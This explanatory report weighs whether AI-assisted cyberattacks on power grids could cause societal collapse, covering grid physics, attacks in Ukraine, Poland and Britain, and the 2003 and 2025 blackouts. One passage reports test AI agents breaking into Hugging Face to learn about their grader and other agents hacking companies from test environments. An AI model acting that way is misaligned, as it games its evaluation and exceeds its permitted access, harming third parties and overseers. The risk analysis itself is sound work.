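# Could AI-assisted cyberattacks on power grids cause societal collapse?

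## The claim, its six links, and how a power grid works

A power grid is the network of power stations, lines, substations and control centres that supplies a region with electricity. Computers control the grid, and hackers have used them to cut power to parts of Ukraine for a few hours at a time. AI systems have become good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Some writers on AI risk and national security combine these two developments into a much larger claim, that attackers helped by AI could black out a large region for so long that water and food supplies fail, public order breaks down, and society collapses.

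The fear has a factual basis in society's dependence on electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid, lists hospitals, emergency responders, water treatment and transport among the services that need uninterrupted power. It is uncertain how severe a failure a cyberattack could cause and how much AI adds to the threat.

### Six links

The claim is really six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

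1. Attackers can get into the systems that control a grid and cut the power.
2. The outage can spread to tens of millions of people (a wide-area blackout).
3. AI makes this much easier or more likely.
4. The outage can last weeks or months.
5. Water, food and medical care then fail faster than relief arrives.
6. Those losses feed on each other until society collapses.

Links 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 form a sequence of events, and if any of them does not hold, the sequence stops short of collapse. Link 3 concerns AI uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. If link 3 does not hold, there may still be a danger, but AI has little to do with it.

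The chance of the full sequence is the chance of link 1, multiplied by the chance of link 2 given link 1, and so on. For illustration, if each of the five events had an 80 percent chance once the one before it had happened, the full sequence would have a chance of about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it would have a chance of about 3 percent. Each chance has to take the earlier links into account because an attacker strong enough to black out a whole region is also more likely than an ordinary hacker to be able to keep it dark. Multiplying the chances for an ordinary hacker would therefore make collapse look less likely than it is.

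Where the chain breaks also matters. If it breaks at link 2, a town loses power for an afternoon. If it breaks at link 6, tens of millions of people have gone without power, water and medical care for weeks, and many have died, but the society recovers. Someone who thinks collapse is very unlikely could still reasonably spend a great deal to prevent such a catastrophe.

Writing on this subject often treats evidence for one link as evidence for all six. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opens in an imagined 2030 with mass power outages, empty wallets, grounded flights, failing ventilators and chaos. As evidence that this is plausible, it cites the hacking skill of Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic chose not to release to the public. Mythos succeeded at 73 percent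 of expert-level tasks in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into practice computers to retrieve a hidden piece of text. That is decent evidence for part of link 3, but it has no bearing on how long a blackout would last or whether anyone would go hungry.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, opens its account of AI-enabled infrastructure collapse with past attacks on a fuel pipeline, a shipping company and Ukraine's grid. The attack on Ukraine's grid supports link 1, but all three victims resumed operations. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) reported a senior US energy official's warning that an expanding grid gives adversaries more to attack, and noted that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach. This warning also concerns link 1.

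Disproving any one of the six links is enough to refute the claim. For example, convincing evidence that operators can always restore power within days would refute it, even if AI made every intrusion trivial.

### AI as a tool, and AI acting with no one intending an attack

Opinions on the claim vary widely. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, argued in a 2026 newsletter that AI able to carry out entire attacks on critical infrastructure unaided could be a "superweapon" comparable to nuclear weapons. Johansmeyer (2025) responds to such fears in *Lights Out*, arguing that the chain from cyberattack to blackout to chaos has no historical support. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, treats the extreme case as possible but limited by operational capacity, meaning the people, skills, money,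 access and coordination an attacker can bring to an operation.

Johansmeyer and the Center for AI Safety disagree partly because Johansmeyer reasons from past attacks and blackouts, while the Center reasons from AI systems that could one day carry out a whole attack. A reassuring record is weaker evidence when attackers' tools are changing quickly. It is still stronger evidence about links 5 and 6 than about the other links, because better hacking does not change how long a city can manage without running water.

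In most versions of the claim, a government, criminal group or individual decides to attack, picks the target, and uses AI as a tool to search for flaws, write code or run many intrusions at once. The motive is human, and so are some of the restraints, such as a state's fear of retaliation.

AI can also do damage that nobody told it to do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information about the automated system that graded their tests. The Center for AI Safety reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic then found that its own agents had hacked into companies from test environments that should have been secure.

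The difference matters a lot for a grid, because someone who wants a blackout will work to prolong it, while agents that end up inside a utility's network during some other task have no reason to. Such an accident is therefore relevant mainly to link 1. An AI system that sought a blackout for its own ends would be different, but the Hugging Face break-in was not such a case. The break-in is also relevant to coordination, one of the ingredients GovAI regards as scarce, because hundreds of agents divided up a complicated job and carried it out, although their target was a web company and not a power utility.

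### How a power grid works

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) describes each large North American grid as "essentially one large machine" with three parts: generation, transmission and distribution. Power plants generate electricity, and most large ones do so by using steam, gas, water or wind to turn a turbine. Transmission lines carry the electricity in bulk at high voltage. Distribution lines, generally below 100,000 volts, carry it from local substations to homes and businesses.

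Transformers raise the voltage for long-distance transmission to reduce the power lost as heat, then lower it again near the customer. A line carrying current *I* through resistance *R* loses power equal to *I*²*R*, while the power it delivers depends on voltage multiplied by current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, so the loss falls to a quarter.

Utilities began as separate local systems and joined up, especially after the Second World War, because big plants produced cheaper electricity and neighbours could cover for one another's breakdowns. North America now has four interconnections, the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Québec, and within each one all the generators turn in step. Only a few small direct-current ties run between them, so a disturbance in one does not readily pass to another. This limits link 2, because a single spreading failure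 could not black out the entire United States. Such a failure could still be very large, since the Eastern Interconnection alone covers about two-thirds of the continental US and a good part of Canada.

A power grid is delicate because it stores very little electricity. Generators must produce power at the moment customers use it. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, shows how well supply matches demand. In North America the target is 60 hertz. FERC compares the system to a water tank in which generation flows in, demand flows out, and the water level is the frequency. When generation falls short, the frequency drops, and a large enough deviation in either direction can damage turbines by making them vibrate.

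If a large generator in Kentucky fails, the grid's frequency dips from Miami to Toronto. The momentum of the heavy turbines still spinning slows the fall. Within a fraction of a second, governors, which sense the speed of each turbine's shaft, let in more steam. Automatic controls then raise output across the interconnection. If that isn't enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers, causing a small blackout to prevent a total one.

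A protective relay monitors measurements such as current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when something is wrong, for instance when a tree touches a line. Many faults pass quickly, so the relay often reconnects the line after a short delay and keeps it disconnected only if the fault is still there. Relays protect equipment by taking lines and generators out of service. The power those lines were carrying moves at once onto every remaining path, because operators cannot control the flow of alternating current the way valves control water. The remaining lines heat up, stretch and sag. If they touch trees or exceed their limits, their relays disconnect them too.

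To prevent this, operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the system can lose its most important generator or line at any moment without overloading the rest. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state that could survive another. Most areas can withstand two or more losses at once. The rule works well against lightning, falling branches and worn-out parts because these seldom disable many important sites in the same half hour. An attacker could do so deliberately. This is the main reason a cyberattack could in principle do more damage than ordinary accidents, and it makes the number of sites an attacker can hit together more important than the harm at any one of them.

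People supervise all this from control rooms, none of which runs the whole grid. In the United States, about 101 balancing authorities match supply to demand in their own areas, and about 174 transmission operators look after local high-voltage networks. Reliability coordinators oversee both and have authority to act in emergencies. There are 13 in the Eastern Interconnection, two in the Western and one in Texas. Breaking into one control room does not give an intruder control of the others. But North America has nearly 3,500 utility organisations to defend, and their budgets and staffing vary.

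### Information technology and operational technology

Like any other company, a utility has information technology (IT), the office computers it uses for email, billing and staff accounts. It also has operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, turbines and pumps. *Operational Technology Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines OT broadly as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives separate advice for these systems because they have unusual performance, reliability and safety requirements. For example, restarting a computer that is controlling a turbine is a more serious decision than restarting an office mail server in the middle of the day.

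For many years utilities kept their control systems isolated. According to FERC, companies have increasingly connected them to corporate networks and the internet, which could give outsiders an electronic route in. An intruder who reaches the corporate network (IT) must still take a separate step to reach the control systems (OT). The standard defence, called defence in depth, places several barriers along the way, so an intruder who gets past one may set off an alarm at another.

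A headline about hackers "breaching" a utility may therefore mean only that they stole emails, which harms the company but doesn't cut off power. Link 1 requires hackers to control OT, or to disrupt IT so badly that the company shuts down its own equipment as a precaution.

### Two meanings of "cascade"

Engineers and disaster researchers mean different things by "cascade". CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure terms, lists the definitions together. NERC, the body that writes US grid reliability standards, defines cascading as the uncontrolled successive loss of parts of the power system after an incident at any location. This is a grid cascade, in which each automatic disconnection overloads or destabilises the next part of the network. The blackout of August 2003 was a grid cascade that began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada into New York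 and New England.

The other meaning goes back to *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). The paper defines a cascade as a disruption in one infrastructure that causes a component of a second infrastructure to fail, disrupting that infrastructure as well. This is a cross-sector cascade, the spread of failure from electricity to water, fuel, telephones, food and hospitals. The paper's examples include the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's prolonged power crisis. Lewis and Petit, of Argonne National Laboratory in the US, add that failures moving between infrastructures can escalate and make a crisis larger.

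Link 2 depends on a grid cascade, or on an attacker who does the same damage site by site. Links 5 and 6 depend on a cross-sector cascade. A grid cascade is driven by electrical physics, and stability problems can develop within milliseconds to minutes. A cross-sector cascade is slower because it depends on things like stored water, spare fuel and the speed of repair crews, so people have time to intervene. Power can be back the day after a grid cascade, with little harm outside the grid, so proof that grids can fail this way is not proof that food and water supplies would also fail.

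### What counts as societal collapse

Scholars disagree about what collapse is. Many define it by political structure. In 1988 the anthropologist Joseph Tainter called it a rapid and significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity, and others look for states breaking into smaller units. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as fragmentation or state failure, together with a fairly rapid and enduring loss of capital and of the system's identity. The paper treats large-scale death and illness as a possible result of collapse.

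Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, object that a society can become simpler without coming to harm. The Byzantine Empire sharply cut the size of its government in the 7th century, and by Tainter's own account this rejuvenated it. They propose instead that a system collapses when it loses collective capacity, leading to a pervasive and hard-to-reverse loss of basic functions. Societal collapse happens when failures in one system bring down others until the society cannot meet its population's basic needs. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, specify that the society must fail to meet the basic needs of the majority, which include at least water, food and security.

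The second approach fits blackouts much better, because the worry about a power cut is that people will lose necessities such as running water for a long time, not that a social hierarchy will flatten. For this claim, societal collapse means a lasting loss, over a large area, of the ability to supply basic needs and keep order, with great loss of life. The hardest condition to meet is that the loss must last, since pumps start again when the power returns. Either the power must stay off for a very long time, or the damage to everything else must continue after it comes back.

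Disasters, economic crises and civil unrest are less severe than societal collapse but easy to confuse with it. Johansmeyer uses the UN's definition of a disaster, a serious disruption of a community or society at any scale, with human, material, economic or environmental losses. A disaster can kill thousands and still leave the surrounding society able to send help and rebuild. An economic crisis is a loss of output, jobs or savings, and a week without power could cost enormous sums while nearly everyone still had food and water. Civil unrest means protest and political violence, which can break out in a city where every basic service works.

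State failure is closer to societal collapse, but Steel and colleagues distinguish the two as well, because a government can fall while a society's other systems still feed people. Collapse can also be confined to one place. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, call this local collapse and mention Syria's civil war as a suggested example. In a later essay, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo describe Yemen as on the edge of total collapse after almost a decade of conflict. In both countries the damage came with years of war.

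## What cyberattacks have done to power systems so far

Attackers can get into the systems that control a grid and cut the power, so the first link of the claim is true. Hackers have done it in Ukraine at least three times, in 2015, 2016 and 2022. All three outages came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, so the attackers did not need anything like today's AI. It is less clear how much damage such attacks can do.

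### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of systems at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and switched off dozens of substations, hitting all three companies within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Johansmeyer reports that 230,000 people lost power for one to six hours. A customer is an account, usually a household or a business, so the number of people affected was probably higher.

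The attackers probably got in through deceptive emails, and their preparations go back as far as May 2014, according to *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) by CyOTE, a US programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment. They had access for more than six months before the blackout, according to an estimate in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats. They stole passwords and studied the control software, which was different at each company. On the day, they locked operators out of their workstations and opened the breakers with the companies' own controls. Malicious software helped them get in and slowed the repairs, but it did not cause the blackout by itself.

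The attackers put a lot of effort into slowing the repairs. They erased computers, disabled the devices that carry remote commands to substations, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. They also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

Power came back within hours because the companies switched to manual operation. Opening a breaker remotely does not normally damage it, and someone in the substation can close it again. Johansmeyer calls this reversibility, the ease and speed with which people can undo the damage from an attack. The electricity supply was easier and faster to restore than the companies' computers, and all three companies were still running under constraints two months later, when CISA published its account. CISA's team relied mainly on interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence,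 but many separate accounts agreed.

SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. The outage was small when measured in person-hours, the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they were without it. It affected at most 230,000 people for six hours, or about 1.4 million person-hours. A week-long blackout affecting 10 million people would total 1.68 billion, roughly 1,200 times as much.

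A year later, on 17 December 2016, hackers attacked a single high-voltage substation just outside Kyiv. C4ISRNET (2017) reported that the northern part of the city lost power at 11:53 p.m. and had it back by 1:05 a.m. The security company Sophos put the loss at a fifth of the capital's power needs. The outage was shorter than the one in 2015, but the target was more important. This substation belonged to the transmission system, while the 2015 attackers had to switch off dozens of small substations.

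The attackers may have intended much worse damage. Joe Slowik, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, re-examined the malware and concluded that they had also tried to disable protective relays. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes the theory that operators would restore power without working relays, and a surge could then damage transmission equipment that takes a long time to repair or replace. Dragos estimated that the resulting outage might have lasted months or longer.

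The tool failed because its code contained errors, and the attackers also compromised fewer control systems than they tried to. Slowik cautioned that other safeguards might have prevented the damage even if the tool had worked. The attempt is still the most worrying part of the Ukrainian record, because reversing an outage depends on the equipment surviving the attack.

### Ukraine in 2022

US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the 2016 attack. Security researchers call the group responsible Sandworm. Sandworm tried again in April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion.

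The hackers had broken in by February and timed their malware to cut the power on the evening of Friday 8 April, as people came home from work. A Ukrainian deputy energy minister said that 2 million people would have lost power. The hackers had also planted programs to erase computers and hinder recovery. CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say* (2022) reported that unnamed partners warned Ukraine the day before. According to SecurityWeek, the hackers disrupted part of the control system at one station, but defenders prevented any outage. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that Ukraine appeared to have been very lucky.

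Ukrainian accounts of the damage differed. The government's emergency response team originally wrote, in a report leaked to the press, that the hackers had temporarily switched off nine stations. Zhora called that report preliminary, and his agency then acknowledged trouble at only one substation, with at most a brief interruption on one of its lines.

Johansmeyer considers malware that hinders restoration the key innovation of the April attack. The 2015 attackers had already tried several ways of delaying repairs, so the larger change was in scale. The 2015 attack cut power to about 230,000 people, and the April attack was intended to affect 2 million. Johansmeyer also doubts that the outage would have lasted a week even if the attack had worked, because hackers do not knock down lines and poles as hurricanes do. That is plausible for an attack that only opens breakers and erases computers,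 but not for one that destroys transmission equipment, as the 2016 attackers apparently hoped to do.

The hacking group Sandworm cut power in Ukraine in October 2022. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023), an investigation by the security company Mandiant, reports that the group had entered the victim's network by June and may have had access to the control system for up to three months. On 10 October it probably sent commands that opened breakers at substations, and an unplanned outage followed. Missiles began hitting infrastructure in the same city at about the same time. Mandiant didn't say how many people lost power or for how long, but SC Magazine reported that the outage lasted less than a day.

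The October attack took less effort to develop than the earlier ones. Proska and colleagues estimate that Sandworm may have developed the part that cut the power in as little as two months, partly because it used tools already present in the victim's control software. The attack was also simpler than those in 2015 and 2016, which combined several kinds of sabotage. In October the group sent switching commands and, two days later, erased office computers but not the control system. Proska and colleagues thought this might point to poor coordination between people or teams. If so, even a military intelligence agency with years of practice on one country's grid lacked some of the coordination that GovAI counts as part of operational capacity.

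Experts had expected Russian hackers to do more in the war. Zhora gave three reasons why they had not: an army already bombing civilian targets has little need for covert attacks, Ukraine's defences had improved with foreign help, and sophisticated attacks take a lot of time. Missiles caused far larger blackouts later in 2022.

Ukraine was not the only target that year. Johansmeyer reports that India thwarted a Chinese cyberattack on its grid in 2022.

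### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked the devices that let grid companies monitor and control the sites remotely. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. It found that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

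Hitting 30 sites in one day was still an achievement, and it matters for link 2. The attackers exploited a common-mode weakness, meaning one flaw or supplier that many sites share. The farms used similar equipment and allowed remote logins without a second proof of identity, and CERT Polska noted that the industry often reuses passwords across sites. The attackers had also automated at least part of the destruction. Because the sites were small, the total loss could only have been modest. The same method would be far more dangerous against a few dozen large power stations, but large stations are less likely to share one simple weakness.

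The larger of the two heat and power plants supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Between March and July, intruders explored its network, showing particular interest in industrial control systems, and stole its password database. In December, attackers tried to erase the plant's computers, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind both episodes.

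Attackers got further at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces their route to it from a compromised wind farm through a private mobile data network run by a grid company. They explored the plant's systems for about a week. Around 7 a.m. on 29 December they stopped the controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

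The plant's staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the control programs. The plant briefly stopped producing, but no customers lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased logs that investigators would have wanted.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks in Poland. CERT Polska traced the infrastructure behind them to a group it calls Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reported that analysts link this group to the FSB, Russia's security service, and that the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to a different group. CERT Polska found some similarities to Sandworm's tools, but too few to determine who was responsible. It also judged that a large language model had probably written most of one data-erasing script, which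 makes Poland the only case here with published signs of AI use.

### Britain and Germany in 2026

In July 2026 a cyberattack took a small British power plant offline for four days. The Telegraph, which broke the story, blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. The British government has confirmed the incident but has not attributed it to anyone (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). A spokesperson said there was never any risk to the wider energy system.

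The four-day shutdown was the longest in any of these cases, but the attack had no noticeable effect on Britain's electricity supply. The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high. Many peaker plants run for just a few hours a week. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of much larger generators, so how long a single plant stays offline is a poor guide to how long customers would go without power.

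The case is more worrying as evidence of what hackers are willing to try. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai, who warned that the next attack could hit several small operators at once. Poland had already experienced something similar, and more than 30 US water utilities suffered a coordinated attack around the same time as the British plant. The British government has not explained how the hackers got in, so it isn't clear whether they reached the plant's control systems or the company shut the plant down as a precaution.

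Some attacks on power grids do not involve hacking. On 1 September 2026, saboteurs struck two sites in Germany. Associated Press' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026) reported that police found several explosive devices at a substation in the north-east, where a few had caused short circuits. According to the broadcaster DW, investigators believe that someone used more than 20 homemade rockets there to fire conductive material onto power lines. At a power station near Cologne, several units were out of operation for several days. Investigators have linked letters claiming responsibility to a 48-year-old suspect. Neither attack caused a power outage, so the effect on supply was about the same as in the British case. This suggests that hacking is not yet an especially powerful way to attack a grid.

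### Access without an attack

Hackers can also break into a utility and keep hidden access, sometimes for years, so that they could disrupt it later. This is called prepositioning. The best-known case involves Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. China denies this.

In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies published a joint advisory on the hacking group Volt Typhoon. They had confirmed intrusions at US organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and in some cases the group had kept its access for at least five years. Its behaviour and choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was positioning itself on office networks so it could later move into control systems and disrupt them. They were particularly concerned that it might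 do this during a crisis or war with the United States.

Dragos later described a case in which Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small public utility in Massachusetts. The group took information about the utility's operating procedures and grid layout, but nobody lost power.

The advisory is good evidence that a capable state wants the option of disrupting American infrastructure and has done some of the slow preparatory work. In Ukraine the attackers needed months inside a network before they could cut the power, and an attacker who has already spent those months could act much sooner after deciding to attack. But most of the access the agencies described was to office networks (IT). The attackers would still have had to get into the control systems (OT), learn to operate them, and do this at many utilities at once. Defenders can also find and remove hidden access,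 so attackers can't be sure that access from two years ago will still work when they attack.

Espionage is hard to tell from preparation for sabotage until the sabotage happens. The intruders in the large Polish plant in the spring of 2025 stole passwords and looked at industrial systems, as a spy might. The attempt to erase the plant's computers came months later. Static Tundra, the group that CERT Polska suspects, was already known for its interest in energy companies, but no one had publicly described a destructive attack by it before. A record of only spying is therefore weak evidence that a group will not attempt sabotage.

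Long access does not guarantee that an attack will have much effect. The attackers at the large Polish plant may have had access for nine months, but they achieved nothing because security software stopped them. At the smaller plant, attackers stopped a turbine after less than two weeks of access.

### How much the record can prove

Johansmeyer reviewed the Cyber Operations Tracker, a public list of state-sponsored incidents kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Of the 873 incidents it listed from 2005 to 2023, only eight were attacks on energy infrastructure that destroyed data or involved sabotage.

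That count of eight includes attacks on nuclear sites that may have been connected with weapons programmes, which have little to do with blackouts. It may also include attempts that left nobody without power, because the tracker uses the same label for failed and successful attacks. For example, it labels both the failed April 2022 attempt (Council on Foreign Relations, *Targeting of Ukrainian power stations*, 2022) and the successful 2016 attack (Council on Foreign Relations, *A compromise causes a power outage in Kiev, Ukraine*, 2016) as "Sabotage". The period ends before the attacks in Poland and Britain.

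No public list of incidents is complete. Johansmeyer argues that unrecorded attacks probably had limited consequences. This is convincing for large blackouts, which nobody can hide, but less convincing for small ones, because people can mistake the cause. The smaller Polish plant was undergoing maintenance on the day of the attack, and its managers first blamed a contractor's engineers. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The October 2022 outage in Ukraine became public 13 months later. Press reports have also described a US cyber role in the January 2026 blackout in Caracas, so Ukraine may not be the only country where hackers have cut the power.

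The record may also be mild because states are saving their best access for a war. Revealing it in peacetime would invite retaliation and prompt defenders to close the gap. The war in Ukraine is a partial test. Russia had a strong motive, was already at war, and had years of experience with Ukraine's grid. Its known results from 2022 are one foiled attack and one outage of less than a day. This counts against the idea that Russia had a devastating capability in reserve. It is weaker evidence about China, which has not fought such a war, and about countries whose defenders have had less practice than Ukraine's.

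Johansmeyer and Zhora both give defenders much of the credit for the small effects. Johansmeyer says that more than 90 percent of the losses from large-scale cyber incidents of all kinds since 1998 occurred by 2008, and attributes this to better security. The Polish attacks fit this explanation, since security software protected the large plant while attackers did real damage at farms with weak login rules. But if defence explains the small effects so far, they are less reassuring about AI, because they reflect the current balance between attackers and defenders, which AI could change in either direction.

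Luck and the attackers' mistakes also helped limit the damage. A coding error protected Kyiv's relays in 2016, and a future attacker might not make the same error. Johansmeyer objects to reasoning from near misses, because an event that could have been worse could equally have been milder. That is a fair point about accidents, but it is weaker for the attacks of 2016 and April 2022, because researchers examined the malware and found that its makers had intended a larger result.

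Even a complete record of cyberattacks on power grids would be too short to show whether a catastrophic one is rare or impossible. Johansmeyer, writing in 2025, knew of no cyberattack that had caused a blackout affecting tens of millions of people. If such attacks happened at random at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years would be *e*^(−20*r*). If *r* were 0.15, or about one attack every seven years, that chance would be 5 percent, so 20 years without one is fairly strong evidence against a rate that high. If *r* were 0.02, or one every 50 years, the chance would be 67 percent. The calculation also assumes that attackers are no more capable now than they were in 2005.

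The record is more informative about how much work these attacks take and how they end. The table compares the cases for which investigators, officials or journalists have published enough detail.

| Case | Attacker | How far they got | Who lost power | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Russian state hackers, according to the US government | Controls of three distribution companies | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Staff switched to manual operation |
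| Ukraine, December 2016 | Sandworm (Russian military intelligence) | One transmission substation | Part of Kyiv, about a fifth of the city's demand | 72 minutes | Operators restored power; the attempt to disable relays failed |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | Sandworm | Part of the control system at one substation | At most one line, briefly; 2 million people intended | None, or very brief | Defenders stopped the attack after a warning |
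| Ukraine, October 2022 | Sandworm | Substation controls | Not disclosed | Less than a day | Not disclosed |
| Poland, December 2025: wind and solar farms | Suspected Russian group; investigators disagree on which | Control devices at 30 or more sites | Nobody | None | Farms kept generating |
| Poland, December 2025: large heat and power plant | As above | Company network, with high-level access | Nobody | None | Security software blocked the attack |
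| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat and power plant | As above | Controllers for a turbine and water treatment | Nobody | Short stoppage at the plant | Staff reset the controllers and loaded backups |
| Britain, July 2026 | Iran-linked hackers, according to the press; no official attribution | Not disclosed | No noticeable effect on supply | Plant offline for four days | Plant returned to service |
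| United States, Volt Typhoon, advisory of 2024 | Chinese state, according to the US government | Mostly office networks | Nobody | Access for five years or more in some cases | No known disruption |

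## What it would take to black out a large region for a week

No cyberattack on the public record has blacked out tens of millions of people, but accidents have. In August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and in April 2025 another covered mainland Spain and Portugal. Both are good evidence of how a small disturbance can grow into a large blackout and how long such a blackout tends to last.

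### The 2003 blackout in North America

The 2003 blackout began slowly. In the early afternoon of 14 August, a power plant near Cleveland shut down. Soon afterwards, the alarm software in the local utility's control room failed without the operators noticing. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that had grown too tall, and relays disconnected them. All three were carrying less power than their limits allowed.

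The power from those lines moved onto smaller lines nearby, which overloaded, and more than a dozen disconnected. Just before 4:06 p.m. a relay on another high-voltage line responded to heavy current and low voltage as if they were a fault and disconnected that line too.

From then on the failure spread too quickly for anyone to stop it. Power that had been flowing through Ohio surged along other routes, including the long way round Lake Erie, and relays disconnected the lines it overloaded. Much of the north-east broke away from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection with too little generation to meet its own demand. By 4:13 p.m. most of that area had lost power, and more than 500 generating units had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

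The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) groups the causes under four headings: the utility did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, its operators did not know what was happening that afternoon, it had not trimmed the trees along its lines, and the regional coordinators gave too little help diagnosing the trouble. The task force also found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time, about 2 percent of the demand eventually lost, would probably have prevented the blackout.

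The alarm failure is the part of this story most relevant to hacking. Operators can use the 30 minutes that the N-1 criterion allows only if they know about the loss. In Ohio they had an hour between the first line failure and the last, but a computer fault kept them from using most of it.

### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout took seconds, and the problem was too much voltage rather than too much current. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse, without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long lines carrying little power tend to supply reactive power, so the voltage on a lightly loaded grid tends to rise.

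ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which found no single cause for the blackout. At about 10:30 on 28 April, the voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably. Around midday, power flows between Spain and the rest of Europe began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators damped these swings with an agreed procedure, but this also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

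Several things that should have held the voltage down then did too little, as ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) sets out:

- Spain used shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but its operators switched them by hand. They had disconnected some of them earlier, when the swings pushed the voltage down. At 12:32 p.m. only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in service, and there was no time to add the rest.
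- Solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. When their output fell, they absorbed less.
- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules required.
- Spain allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected to protect themselves.

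At 12:32:57 p.m. a group of generators in southern Spain disconnected, removing 355 megawatts from the grid. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 a second after that. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and pushed more generators past their limits. Small rooftop solar systems disconnected as well. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, which also reports that the system had met the N-1 criterion all morning.

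Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers as a last defence, activated but failed. It helps when the frequency is falling, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which raises the voltage, and the voltage was already too high.

Spain lost just over 2,000 megawatts in the first three disconnections, an amount that a large grid can usually survive. The first failures in Ohio were also ordinary. A small disturbance can black out a fragile grid, but it may take an enormous one to black out a grid in good condition, so the number of sites an attacker would have to hit varies. To exploit a fragile grid, an attacker would also have to know that it was fragile that day, which the operators in Spain and Ohio did not know about their own grids.

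### Why the equipment usually survives

A cascading blackout spreads because relays disconnect equipment before an overload can damage it. Most of the lines, transformers and generators therefore stay intact, and operators can run them again once they have reconnected the network.

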